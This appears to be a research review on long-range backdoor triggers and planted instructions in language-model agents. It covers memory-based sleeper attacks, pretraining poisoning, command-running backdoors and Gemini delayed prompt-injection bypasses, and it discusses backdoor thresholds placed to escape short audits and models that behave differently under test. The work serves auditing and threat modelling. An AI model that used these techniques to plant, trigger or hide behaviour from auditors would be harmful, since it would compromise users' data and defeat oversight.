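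In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) stored an attack's progress in an agent's ordinary long-term memory. A trigger in the first session makes the agent record the current stage of the attack, and the software loads this memory into the prompt of each later session. The agent collects the target data when it has access to files, then sends the data out when it later has network access. If the tools it needs are missing, it leaves the record in place and waits.

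In tests over five sessions, four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters completed every step of the attack in 72% to 95% of runs. Without the initial trigger, they attempted the final step in less than 1% of runs. Each training example covered a single session, with the attack's current stage already in memory, so the models had never trained on a complete attack. An attack can therefore last much longer than any training example if storage connects the sessions, and the model doesn't have to look far back in its context to carry it out.

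The backdoor that Zhang and colleagues trained needs no count, but the trigger word in the model's earlier reply has to remain in context.

| Backdoor | Where it keeps track | What can reset or disrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| *MetaBackdoor* | relative token positions | shortening the input |
| *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* | message markers in context | dropping old turns |
| Ding and colleagues | module added to the model | reloading the model, by default |
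| Imu and colleagues | controller outside the model | removing the controller |
| Salem and colleagues | invisible characters in old outputs | stripping those characters |
| Dai and colleagues | the agent's long-term memory | clearing that memory |

An auditor who has only the weights and runs them with trusted software can ignore the designs that need an added module or controller. The other four remain possible, though two also require the application to feed the model's old outputs or memory notes back to it.

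### Whether an attacker could choose any depth

*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* suggests that an attacker could choose a turn beyond the point where audits normally stop, since long conversations take more resources to test. This is plausible, but the experiments were much shorter than the long sessions where it would matter. The length threshold was 90 tokens, and the longest conversations had 15 exchanges. No published test seems to have measured how precise either kind of trigger is at 100,000 tokens or after hundreds of turns.

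A rough length threshold is a more plausible trigger at that depth than an exact length. In rotary encoding, a pair of numbers that takes 400,000 tokens to turn once rotates by 45° between positions 50,000 and 100,000, which a model could learn to detect. From one token to the next, it rotates by only 0.0009°. Faster pairs rotate more between neighboring positions, but their angles repeat many times over a long input.

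Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, analyzed this trade-off for a single attention head. They measured how much a score $S$ changes when the distance $m$ grows by one token, relative to the combined size $U$ of the score's components:

$$g(m) = \frac{|S(m+1) - S(m)|}{U}$$

Fast-turning pairs make this change larger, but over long ranges they can also reverse which of two tokens gets the higher score. Wu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed comparison between two tokens can't both stay stable and distinguish neighboring positions beyond some context length. This makes a backdoor that activates at exactly 100,000 tokens seem difficult, but doesn't rule one out, because a model has many heads and layers, and Wu and colleagues didn't test backdoors.

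An attacker may not need that precision. In the prompt-leaking attack, activation rose from 15% to 100% over a range of seven tokens, about 11% of the 64-token threshold. If that range grew in proportion to the threshold, it would span about 11,000 tokens at a threshold of 100,000. This is only a guess from one small experiment, but a backdoor meant for long sessions could still be useful with a range that wide.

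Training on long inputs also seems practical. If 90 poisoned examples of 100,000 tokens each were enough, they would total 9 million tokens, and training would also need ordinary examples on both sides of the threshold. Ordinary examples matter a lot. When the turn-number backdoor was trained without the terms that preserved normal replies and penalized early activation, the fixed sentence appeared on about 94% of the turns where it shouldn't have.

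It is less clear whether a threshold learned on short texts would still work in much longer ones. A model trained on poisoned texts only slightly longer than 90 tokens might learn to activate only within a limited range of lengths, and so fail to activate at 10,000 tokens. Changes to the position encoding could also move the threshold. If stretching positions makes a short text look long, slowing the rotations to extend the context window should make a long text look shorter, so a backdoor planted before the extension might need more tokens to activate. Nobody appears to have tested this.

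The product also limits which thresholds are useful to an attacker. If the system prompt alone exceeds the threshold, the backdoor is active from the first message, and even a short test could reveal it. Compaction sets an upper limit. If an agent compacts at 150,000 tokens and continues from 20,000, a backdoor with a 200,000-token threshold would never activate. One with a 100,000-token threshold would be active for the last 50,000 of every 130,000 new tokens, or about 38% of a long session. It would turn off after each compaction and return as the context refilled, so an auditor who tested only right after a compaction would miss it.

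## Instructions planted now to be carried out later

A planted instruction, such as one for a coding agent to change a setting once all the tests pass, needs no backdoor. It works only if the instruction is still in the context when the tests pass and the model connects the two.

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later while busy with something else. They contrast it with retrospective memory, which is recalling a fact on request. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the psychology as four steps: forming an intention, retaining it, recognizing the moment to act, and carrying it out. Someone who forgets to stop at the pharmacy can usually still say, if asked, that they meant to pick up a prescription, which shows that they retained the intention but didn't recognize the moment to act.

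Language models have a similar difficulty. The news that the tests have passed doesn't mention the note, unlike the final question in a retrieval benchmark, which refers to the text the model has to find. *ProMemAgent* (2026) points out that the model then has to use the current situation as the retrieval cue, and that situation may be only indirectly related to the earlier text.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it at the same distance

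*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same conversations to test whether a model brings up an earlier detail without being asked and whether it can recall that detail when asked. For example, a user might mention early on that a cello is in the trunk of their taxi. After a stretch of unrelated conversation, the user says they have arrived, and the model should remind them about the cello. In the matched test, the same conversation ends with a direct question about where the cello is.

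GPT-4o answered the direct questions correctly at least 98% of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of context. It gave unprompted reminders over 90% of the time when the context held only the two relevant exchanges, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. The rate for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, fell from 96% to 44%. The extra text went between the fact and the later event, so it increased both the distance between them and the total length, and either could have caused the drop. Lost information explains very little of GPT-4o's drop, because the model could nearly always find the fact when asked.

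GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do better. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort gave the reminder in 98% of conversations of about 2,500 tokens and in 93% at 40,000. When the user's last message also contained an unrelated request, the rates were 92% and 78%. But GPT-5.2 often warned people about problems they had already solved. In short conversations where the risk was gone, it correctly gave no reminder only 44% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. Some of its high score may therefore come from a tendency to give reminders whether or not they are needed.

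The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 with an explicit version of each early message, in which the user asked the model to warn them if they forgot. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model then acted correctly.

| Type of task | Fact only, short | With request, short | Fact only, 40K tokens | With request, 40K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking where something is | 57% | 100% | 32% | 81% |
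| Deadlines and times | 59% | 81% | 26% | 58% |
| Applying a rule the user stated | 96% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Resuming an interrupted task | 96% | 98% | 73% | 89% |

Rules held up best, and they also worked about 90% of the time at 100,000 tokens in the main distance test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shared wording, because an event that falls under a rule usually repeats words from the rule. In most other tasks, the fact and the later event shared no content words.

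An attacker's instruction would normally be explicit and name its own condition, so it is more like the rules than the cello. It would probably work better at a distance than the drop to under 40% suggests, provided the model doesn't recognize it as malicious and ignore it.

The model's work between the early fact and the later event may also matter. In another test, Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved a competition math problem between the two. The reminder rate fell from about 76% when the solution took 3,000 tokens to about 40% when it took 50,000. Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the rate was 47% after correct answers and 38% after wrong ones. The researchers see this gap as a sign that hard problems use up spare reasoning capacity. But with only 272 correct and 143 wrong answers, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

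### Added tasks and closing reminders

A model can also fail to follow an instruction over a much shorter distance. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave models formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase, along with trivia questions, math problems or an article to summarize. The study ran over 8,000 prompts on o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

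Without an added task, the models followed 86% to 89% of the instructions. Added tasks lowered compliance by 2 to 21 percentage points according to the abstract, but by 1 to 20 according to the main results table. Five math problems lowered it the most, by 17 to 20 points in every model.

Compliance fell most for instructions the model had to carry out at the end of its answer. With one added math problem, compliance with the instruction to end on a set phrase fell by 50 percentage points in DeepSeek and 17 in the other two models. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. Mittal suggests this is because a ban applies at every token, while an ending comes up only once, after hundreds of tokens of other text. This is plausible, but the study had only six instructions of each type, so a 50-point drop amounts to three more failures.

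A second version of the prompt put the formatting instruction under a heading marked important and ended with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% in every condition. But this version also removed the writing task that came with the original instruction, so the model had one task instead of two. With a trivia question, answers averaged 248 tokens instead of 558. The reminder may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

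A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the reminder's effect better. It compared prompts with and without the closing reminder, each combining one to five instructions with up to three math problems. The reminder raised compliance by an average of 5.8 points in o4-mini, 2.5 in Llama and 1.7 in DeepSeek. Many prompts already had compliance near 100%, which limited the possible gain. Results for individual conditions, with about ten prompts each, ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. A general reminder to follow all instructions seems to help a little on average, but it isn't dependable when there are several instructions.

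Prompts in the main experiment averaged between about 70 and 890 tokens, and answers between about 250 and 1,150. These results show that a model can fail to carry out an instruction it received a page earlier, but they provide very little evidence about instructions given 100,000 tokens earlier.

### A simulated week of delayed tasks

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests delayed tasks over a longer period. An agent goes through a simulated week in 80 steps. At each step, it reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any earlier task is now due. A task might be to take medicine at 21:00 or to book an appointment when a slot opens. Seven of the 81 scored tasks are cross-day, meaning the agent learns of them on one day and has to act on a later one. Some cues appear only if the agent checks a source such as the clock or email.

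The agent can fail by missing a task that is due or by doing something that isn't, which counts as a false alarm. With $H$ correct actions, $M$ misses and $W$ false alarms, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2H}{2H + M + W}$$

An agent that does 50 of the 81 tasks on time and makes 20 false alarms scores $100/151$, or about 66%. An agent that took every available action at every step would miss no tasks, but its many false alarms would make its score very low.

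The paper tested eight models with several kinds of aid, including a to-do list and periodic prompts. The agent rewrote the short to-do list at every step. The prompts suggested checking for new information but didn't reveal whether anything was due. In one version, the agent decided whether to turn the prompts on.

| Aid | Average F1 | False alarms, eight models together | Cross-day tasks done, out of 56 |
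|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 | 25 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 21 |
| Optional periodic prompts | 65.1% | 178 | 28 |
| Prompts every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 18 |
| Prompts every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 20 |

The eight models averaged 65.1% with optional prompts, a figure the abstract wrongly reports as the best result and credits to a GPT-5.4 agent. With those prompts, GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%, the highest score for any model in the paper, while the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 48.5%.

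The to-do list reduced false alarms by a third but didn't help with cross-day tasks. It could hold only five items, and the agent had to keep the most urgent ones, so tasks for later days were likely to be removed. The difference was only four tasks out of 56, however. Frequent prompts helped agents find cues in sources they had to check, but even with the 30-minute prompts, they completed only about 16% of the tasks that depended on sources other than the clock. These prompts also more than doubled false alarms.

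*PM-Bench* is easier in one respect than an ordinary conversation. Every step includes a menu that describes the available actions, with real tasks mixed among distractions, so the agent only has to decide whether to do a task now and doesn't have to recall what the task was.

The distances are also moderate. In a later test in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026), DeepSeek-Chat processed about 820,000 input tokens over the week without any memory aid. That is about 10,000 per step, so a task from the previous day was probably thousands of tokens back, not hundreds of thousands.

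### Systems built to keep intentions

Zhao and Wu stored each of DeepSeek-Chat's tasks as a record with a condition, an action and a status (pending, done or canceled). At each step, the model extracts new tasks and applies any changes. Ordinary code then selects the records that could be due, and the model checks any outside sources they depend on before deciding what to do. This method raised the model's score from 67.7% to 82.9% and reduced missed cross-day tasks from four of seven to none.

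They present 82.9% as an advance on the earlier best of 65.1%, but DeepSeek-Chat had already beaten 65.1% without aid. The improvement is much smaller against GPT-5.4's 79.1%, which is a fairer comparison. The strongest evidence for the design comes from a small model, Gemma-E2B, whose score rose from 4.2% to 66.2%.

In November 2026, Bei and colleagues published Pro-Memory, which separates keeping an intention from deciding when to act on it. For each intention, it stores the goal, any condition, and links to the supporting messages. When something relevant happens, the model rereads those messages and decides whether to act, wait or look for more information. Pro-Memory removes a one-time intention after the agent acts on it, so the agent won't repeat the action.

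Pro-Memory scored between 70% and 76% on *PM-Bench* with five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score from 52% to 76%, cut the share of missed tasks from 57% to 25%, and lowered false alarms from 0.23 to 0.10 per step. With the two Claude models, Pro-Memory also received feedback from the evaluator after each simulated day and used it on later days. GPT-4o ran without this feedback and scored 70.1%, only one point above the best rival system.

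Discarding the stored intentions whenever something new happened lowered Pro-Memory's score by only about two points. The acting model still had its own context, so it may not have needed the stored copy to remember most tasks. Removing the links to supporting messages lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by more than eight points and more than doubled its false alarms. At the distances tested in *PM-Bench*, deciding when to act seems to be a bigger problem than remembering the intention.

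None of these studies includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude Fable models, so the best current models may score much higher.

### How notes replace distance with relevance

A to-do list shortens the distance in the same way as a memory note loaded into a new session does. If an agent rewrites its list at every step, an instruction from 100,000 tokens back may have a copy only 500 tokens away. The original can then disappear during compaction without affecting the behavior.

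Software can bring stored text back into context in two main ways. It can include the text in every request, usually in the system prompt, or search a memory store and add only what seems relevant. With search, the number of intervening tokens or sessions matters less, but the later request has to resemble the stored text closely enough for the search to find it.

Searching stored text is a poor fit for delayed intentions, because the event that should prompt the action often has little in common with the instruction. In *TriggerBench*, GPT-4.1 was correct 60% of the time with the full conversation in context. Three systems that searched stored text scored between 41% and 53%, and one that kept important facts permanently in the system prompt scored 62%. In Zhao and Wu's tests, DeepSeek-Chat did worse on *PM-Bench* with each of six retrieval-based memory systems than with no memory store.

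In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how relevance affects whether a planted memory is loaded. They put false memories about a user into a memory store, then started new sessions in which a separate model chose which memories to load. The model loaded the false memory in 90% to 98% of sessions on a related subject and in 3% to 18% of sessions on an unrelated one.

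An auditor who measures distance has to find the nearest copy of the instruction, which may be in a summary, a to-do list or a loaded memory.

### Attacks that wait in an agent's stored state

An attacker can use the same storage. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, May 2026) studies what it calls sleeper attacks. Harmful text from an outside source, such as a web page, enters an agent's stored state during one user request and takes effect during a later request that looks harmless. The study compared three places where the text could persist: the conversation itself, a long-term memory, and skills that the agent reuses and updates.

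The attacker could plant an instruction for the agent to follow later, a similar instruction that also made the agent first ask the user for missing details, or a false fact such as a wrong account number. The benchmark has 1,896 cases, most with two user requests. For comparison, some cases attempted the whole attack within one request. Seven models worked with simulated tools, and a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action with the right values. The table gives average success rates across the models.

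| What the attacker planted | Within one request | Conversation | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to act later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction to ask for details, then act | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Attacks worked better across requests than within a single request in all nine comparisons. A model that rejects a harmful instruction when it first appears may still follow it later, so testing only the first encounter can be misleading. GPT-5.4 never followed a planted instruction that remained in the conversation, but it followed about 35% of those stored in memory or a skill. This may be because text in the agent's own memory no longer looks as if it came from a stranger's web page.

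False facts were the most successful overall, probably because they don't require prospective memory. When the user asks for something that involves a saved value, such as a payment to the account on file, the request itself leads the agent to the false value, which it then uses to do what the user asked.

The study's test of distance used only false facts and one model, Qwen3.5-Plus. The researchers inserted harmless requests between the planting and the later request, up to 20 interactions in total.

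| Where the false fact was | Success at the first distance tested | Success at 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 62.7% | 40.7% |
| Memory | 49.3% | 42.7% |
| Skill | 68.5% | 63.1% |

With about 150 cases per figure, only the drop in the conversation is clearly larger than chance would explain. This fits the idea that storage protects text from the effect of distance. But the paper measures distance in interactions, not tokens, and a planted instruction might lose its effect faster than a false fact because the model would also have to recognize when to act.

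The choice of cue made a much larger difference to planted instructions. When the cue was the agent's use of a certain tool, Qwen3.5-Plus followed an instruction in the conversation 12% of the time. When the cue was a mention of time in the user's request, such as a deadline, it did so 88% of the time at the same distance. An auditor who tested only tool-use cues could easily conclude that the model was fairly resistant.

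An agent that fails to follow a planted instruction once may still follow it later. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved an instruction to memory but not followed it, the researchers gave it another chance in a new session. Counting both attempts, the share of saved instructions it followed rose from 41% to 86%. For instructions in skills, the share rose only from 27% to 29%. Starting a new session therefore doesn't make an agent safe if its memory is kept.

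*Injection-Execution Dissociation*, also from May 2026, uses a longer delay. The agent saves an instruction in the first session, goes through two harmless sessions and meets the condition in the fourth. The software discards the earlier conversations, so only the memory store can carry the instruction forward. The test can therefore distinguish use of stored memory from ordinary use of a long context, which a test within one continuous conversation can't do.

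Li and colleagues tested three defenses on four models. Without a defense, 31.8% of the attacks succeeded. Cautionary rules in the agent's prompt lowered this to 21.4%, and a separate model that flagged suspicious tool results lowered it to 19.8%. The best defense also checked each change to memory or skills before saving it, but 16.4% of attacks still succeeded. The attack texts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted them to a defense might do better.

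Pulipaka and colleagues tested an attack that made Kimi K2.6 save false memories about a user's preferences or beliefs 95% of the time. An optimized warning in the system prompt reduced the rate to 6%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it to 65%. The same warning kept the rate at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even against the adapted attack.

After a false memory is saved, the software still has to load it and the model has to use it. When a later conversation was on a related subject, false memories about preferences or beliefs affected the model's behavior in 41% to 74% of complete attacks, depending on the model. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the range was 3% to 66%. When the subject was unrelated, complete attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

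These experiments mainly used simulated environments. Li and colleagues also ran 150 tasks in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with working file, database and web tools in isolated workspaces. Attacks succeeded about 40% of the time with both models they tried, so the problem isn't limited to simulated tools.

### Planted intentions compared with trained backdoors

A planted intention has to pass through more stages than a backdoor. If $S$ is the share of runs in which the instruction survives in the model's input, $N$ the share of those in which the model recognizes the moment, and $C$ the share of those in which it then complies, the overall rate is

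$$R = S\,N\,C$$

Suppose a summary preserves an unrelated instruction 17% of the time, the average that Wang and colleagues found for compaction. If the model then recognizes when to carry it out 80% of the time and always complies, the instruction works in about 14% of runs. A backdoor whose trigger is in the latest message doesn't depend on the summary, because its instruction is in the weights.

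| | Planted intention | Trained backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instruction is | context or storage | weights |
| What must reach the model | instruction and later event | trigger |
| Effect of rewording | usually small if the meaning stays the same | can break the trigger |
| How to remove it | delete every copy | retrain or replace the model |

An auditor can read a planted instruction, at least if it is stored as readable text, and can delete it and repeat the test. Deleting the original may not be enough, since the agent may have copied it into a summary, a memory or a skill. A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary date, so searching the context may turn up nothing suspicious.

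Rewording is less likely to disable a planted instruction than to disable a trigger phrase, because the model responds to the instruction's meaning. For example, "once all the tests pass, change this setting" can remain fully usable after a summary shortens it.

A model may also not carry out a planted instruction because it recognizes the instruction as malicious or gives priority to the user's current request. Training can build in a backdoor that bypasses this judgment, as with the backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

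Neither prospective memory results nor MRCR scores predict how far back in context a backdoor's trigger can be, because training may have built the link between the cue and the later request into the weights.

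## Deciding which distances a threat model should include

Nobody can yet predict how far back a trigger will work in a given model, but an auditor can work out which distances are possible in a given product. For each part of the context, the auditor asks who can write to it, how long it stays, and what harmful actions the model could take later. Text that ends at position $p$ can be at most

$$d_{\max} = L_{\max} - p$$

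tokens from an action, where $L_{\max}$ is the input length at which the software cuts or compacts the context. The minimum depends on how soon the model can act after the text arrives.

The distances below are estimates for a coding agent with a 200,000-token window, which the last part of this section works through.

| Who | What they can write | How long it stays | Possible later action | Plausible distance in tokens |
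|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data supplier | the weights, but nothing in the context | until retraining | anything the model can do | depends on where the cue occurs |
| Model provider | the weights and built-in instructions | the whole session | anything the model can do | 3,000 to 180,000 |
| Application developer | system prompt, tool descriptions | the whole session | any tool call | 3,000 to 180,000 |
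| Document author | web pages, emails, files | until compaction, unless the agent saves it | sending data, running a command | 0 to 180,000 |
| User | messages | until compaction | misusing tools, getting a harmful answer | 0 to 180,000 |
| The model | replies, summaries, notes | replies until compaction, notes across sessions | repeating an earlier mistake or plan | 0 to 180,000 |

The upper limits are nearly the same in every row because compaction sets them. The rows differ more in who has access and how long the text lasts. A training-data supplier is unusual because they can plant a condition but can't put its cue into the context. They need a cue that occurs there anyway, or another way to insert one, such as a web page the agent will read.

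Text can also move from one row to another. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested prompt injection, which hides instructions in material a model reads, on two agent systems that keep memory files. It reports that models sometimes refused a malicious instruction but left it in memory, where a later session could load it. Some agents deleted the instruction, while others moved it to a more trusted place. *MemHarmBench* (2026) therefore tracks separately whether an agent encounters an instruction, keeps it and later uses it.

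### What it takes to plant a condition in training data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, mostly on text from the web. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like chats. In the three backdoor attacks, the trigger came at the end of the user's message, directly before the reply.

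One backdoor made the models produce gibberish, and another made them repeat the prompt. Both persisted after the researchers trained the models to be helpful and harmless chatbots, and the gibberish backdoor did so even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. A third backdoor, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, failed because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, not because the chatbot training removed it. A fourth attack used no trigger and biased the models' comparisons of products and facts.

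Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the 13B model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

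Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The trigger's position varied, but its distance from the behavior was always zero. The test prompts also ended with the trigger. The study therefore shows that a condition is easy to plant, but not that it still works when the trigger appears much earlier in the context.

The researchers found the same dependence on the number of examples when a trigger switched the output from English to German, and when they fine-tuned chat models to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language backdoor. They didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive chatbot training.

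Planting a long-range condition could be harder because a developer may split documents into much shorter training sequences. If those are 4,096 tokens long, a cue and an action 50,000 tokens apart never appear in the same example. The attacker would need the documents to reach a later stage that trains on long inputs, and an outsider can't control that. The share of poisoned data could still be small. If 250 documents of 100,000 tokens each were enough, they would total 25 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the 13B model's data.

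Getting text into the data also takes many attempts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated posting comments on web pages and then ran the pages through the filters that developers use. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the injected comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Multiplied together, these give

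$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, though, far too short to show a model a cue and an action thousands of tokens apart.

They also tested what happens when a developer has a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed unnatural strings, such as those used for gibberish attacks, but kept about two thirds of the false claims. A cue in ordinary language is probably more likely to survive rewriting than a random tag.

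### A backdoor that runs commands

An October 2026 study of agents, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, shows many of these results together. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of three models, then trained the models on clean data to work as command-line agents. The poisoning was meant to make the agents run the attacker's chosen command when the trigger appeared.

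One trigger was a rare string. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which can appear in a user's request without the attacker having to put it there. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced these results at the end of training:

| Trigger | Share of single runs with the command | Share of prompts where any of 32 runs had it |
|---|---|---|
| File path | 50.9% | 92.7% |
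| Rare string | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The paper's abstract gives only the higher figure, about 92%. The first column is the activation rate as this report has used the term so far. The second column is still relevant to a threat model because an attacker may need only one success among many users. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of runs.

The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference to how often the backdoor worked. Some documents showed example conversations in which the trigger led to the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a made-up software changelog. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor worked within 32 runs on only 3.2% of prompts when taught through example conversations, compared with 92.7% when taught through prose. The prose backdoor worked equally well with paths that weren't in the poisoned data.

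The distance at which a cue works might depend on whether the model learned the behavior from example conversations or from a rule in prose. An example conversation shows the cue in a particular place, so a model can learn the place as part of the condition. A rule in prose, such as that a certain kind of path calls for a certain command, doesn't specify a place. A model that learned the rule this way might apply it wherever the path appears, which would make long training examples less necessary than the short-range experiments suggest. The evidence for this is weak so far. Hu and colleagues moved the rare string from a block of text after the request to a random place within the request, and the success rate within 32 runs barely changed (12.5% compared with 10.5%). But the requests were only a few sentences long, and every test had a single turn.

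It also isn't clear that larger models are always easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate rose with model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference with no trigger and found that larger models kept less of the effect after instruction training, from about 40% at 65 million parameters to under 15% at 709 million. The behaviors are different enough that both results could be right.

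### Delayed instructions in Gemini

Planted intentions need no access to training, and security researchers have repeatedly demonstrated them in Google's assistant, Gemini. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* described the first case, which its author found in November 2023, when the assistant was still called Bard. An instruction entered the conversation in text from an untrusted source, and the assistant carried it out after a later message from the user.

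The delay helped the attack because Gemini generally wouldn't use sensitive tools while it was processing an untrusted document. By the next turn, the action looked like something the user had asked for. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how instructions in a document exploited the same weakness to save false facts about the user to Gemini's long-term memory. Google received the report in December 2024 and rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low.

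Google responded more strongly to the next report, in February 2025. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, using calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Some of the attacks controlled devices in an apartment, such as the windows and the boiler. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that detect injected instructions.

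SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how a company researcher tested these defenses and found that simple delayed instructions now failed every time. The researcher then used message notifications to get around the check, and could again open windows and start a video call. The new attack also saved a false name to memory and set up a daily task that read the user's recent messages. SafeBreach reported the attack on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that better classifiers had mitigated it. Google made the fix on its own servers, so users had nothing to install (The Hacker News, 2026).

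In the demonstrations with a delay, the instruction came only about one turn before the action, which was enough to separate the untrusted text from the action it caused. The saved memory could last much longer, since it belonged to the user's account and could affect later conversations on other devices.

### When an attacker would choose a near or a distant cue

An attacker might choose a distant cue to avoid filters that read only the latest message, but checks of recent text can also block actions prompted by distant instructions. SafeBreach's researcher inferred from trial and error that Google's check compared the proposed action with the user's last message and Gemini's last output. If the latest exchange gave no reason to open a window, the check blocked the action, so placing the instruction earlier did not help the attacker.

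The fact that tests stop early is also a weaker reason to include long distances than it seems. A backdoor triggered by a year in the system prompt can activate in the first reply, so a short test that includes the year would expose it. A short test misses the backdoor if it leaves out the year, or if the trigger also requires a later event, such as a request for code. The reason is stronger for structural triggers, such as context length or turn number, because an attacker can set them beyond the point where tests usually end.

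An attacker's best reason to use a distant cue is that products already put some usable text near the start of the context. A system prompt may contain a date, a company name or a file path in every session, and it survives compaction. Someone who can only poison training data can rely on such a cue without access to the product. However, the cue gets further away as the session grows, which may make the backdoor less reliable.

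A near cue is usually the better choice for someone who can write text that arrives shortly before the action. All the poisoning studies above put the trigger in or right next to the request, so the evidence for near cues is much stronger than for distant ones. Near cues also avoid truncation, which in one delivery test removed a cue at the start of the input about four times out of five.

A cue can also be repeated. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), the triggers are combinations of one to five ordinary words from a field such as medicine or streaming. An agent that searches the attacker's website gets back text containing those words and may use them in its reply. The trigger is then close to the next action even if the user never mentions it again.

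An attacker who writes documents, emails or search results will usually prefer a near cue, while one with access only to training data will more often depend on a distant cue. A threat model shouldn't ignore long distances just because the activation rate there may be low. If a backdoor activates in 1% of sessions where the cue is 150,000 tokens back, a product with 10,000 such sessions a day would still have about 100 activations a day.

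### Conditions that nobody planted

Even without an attacker, a model can learn to behave differently on a particular date, in a certain deployment setting, or when the input looks like a test. For example, if training rewards careful behavior only in some environments, the model may learn to be careful only when it recognizes them. The cue is then whatever distinguishes those environments, which may be a single line at the start of the session.

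The distance in this case depends on where such facts appeared in training and where the product puts them, rather than on anyone's choice. Long distances may be more plausible here than with a planted backdoor, because developers train agents on long tasks in which a description of the setting comes first and many of the actions come much later. A condition learned from those tasks has already had to work at a distance, unlike the conditions in the poisoning studies. This argument is based on how such training is laid out, and nobody seems to have measured the effect directly.

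Cues may also appear after the opening line. An agent might find made-up customer names, an empty project history or a folder called "sandbox" long after the system prompt has described the setting. If the model takes any of these as a sign of a test, the nearest one matters more than the opening line.

Behavior can also get worse when a cue loses influence with distance, as might happen with a line that gives the year as 2023 and pushes a coding model toward safe code. Similarly, if a model is careful because its instructions mention a test, a problem may appear only late in the session, when that mention no longer affects it. An auditor might then look for a trigger near the problem and miss the early cue that had stopped working. The threat model should therefore include long sessions in which the distant cue promotes safe behavior, as well as those in which it promotes harmful behavior.

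### A coding agent with a 200,000-token window

Suppose a company uses a coding agent that works like Claude Code and has a persistent notes file. The agent compacts its context 13,000 tokens before the limit of about 200,000, so $L_{\max}$ is about 187,000. In Anthropic's simulation of a session, about 7,850 tokens load before the user's first message. These include 680 tokens of notes, 280 tokens about the environment (such as the working directory and operating system), and 1,800 tokens of project instructions in CLAUDE.md, which load last.

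| Text | Who can change it | Shortest distance | Longest before compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | the model, the user, programs the user runs | 3,000 | 182,000 |
| Environment details | whoever sets up the machine and names the folders | 2,700 | 182,000 |
| Project CLAUDE.md | anyone who can commit to the project | under 100 | 179,000 |
| First user message | the user | 0 | 179,000 |
| File read at token 60,000 | the file's author | 0 | 127,000 |

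The distances in the first three rows reset after each compaction. The simulation assumes that a summary is 12% as long as the conversation it replaces, so the first compaction leaves about 21,500 tokens of summary and 7,400 tokens of startup text. The environment details are then about 24,000 tokens from the next action, plus any files and skills that reload. Over a long session, the distance to the environment details rises to about 182,000 tokens, drops to about 24,000 and rises again. A shorter summary would lower the minimum.

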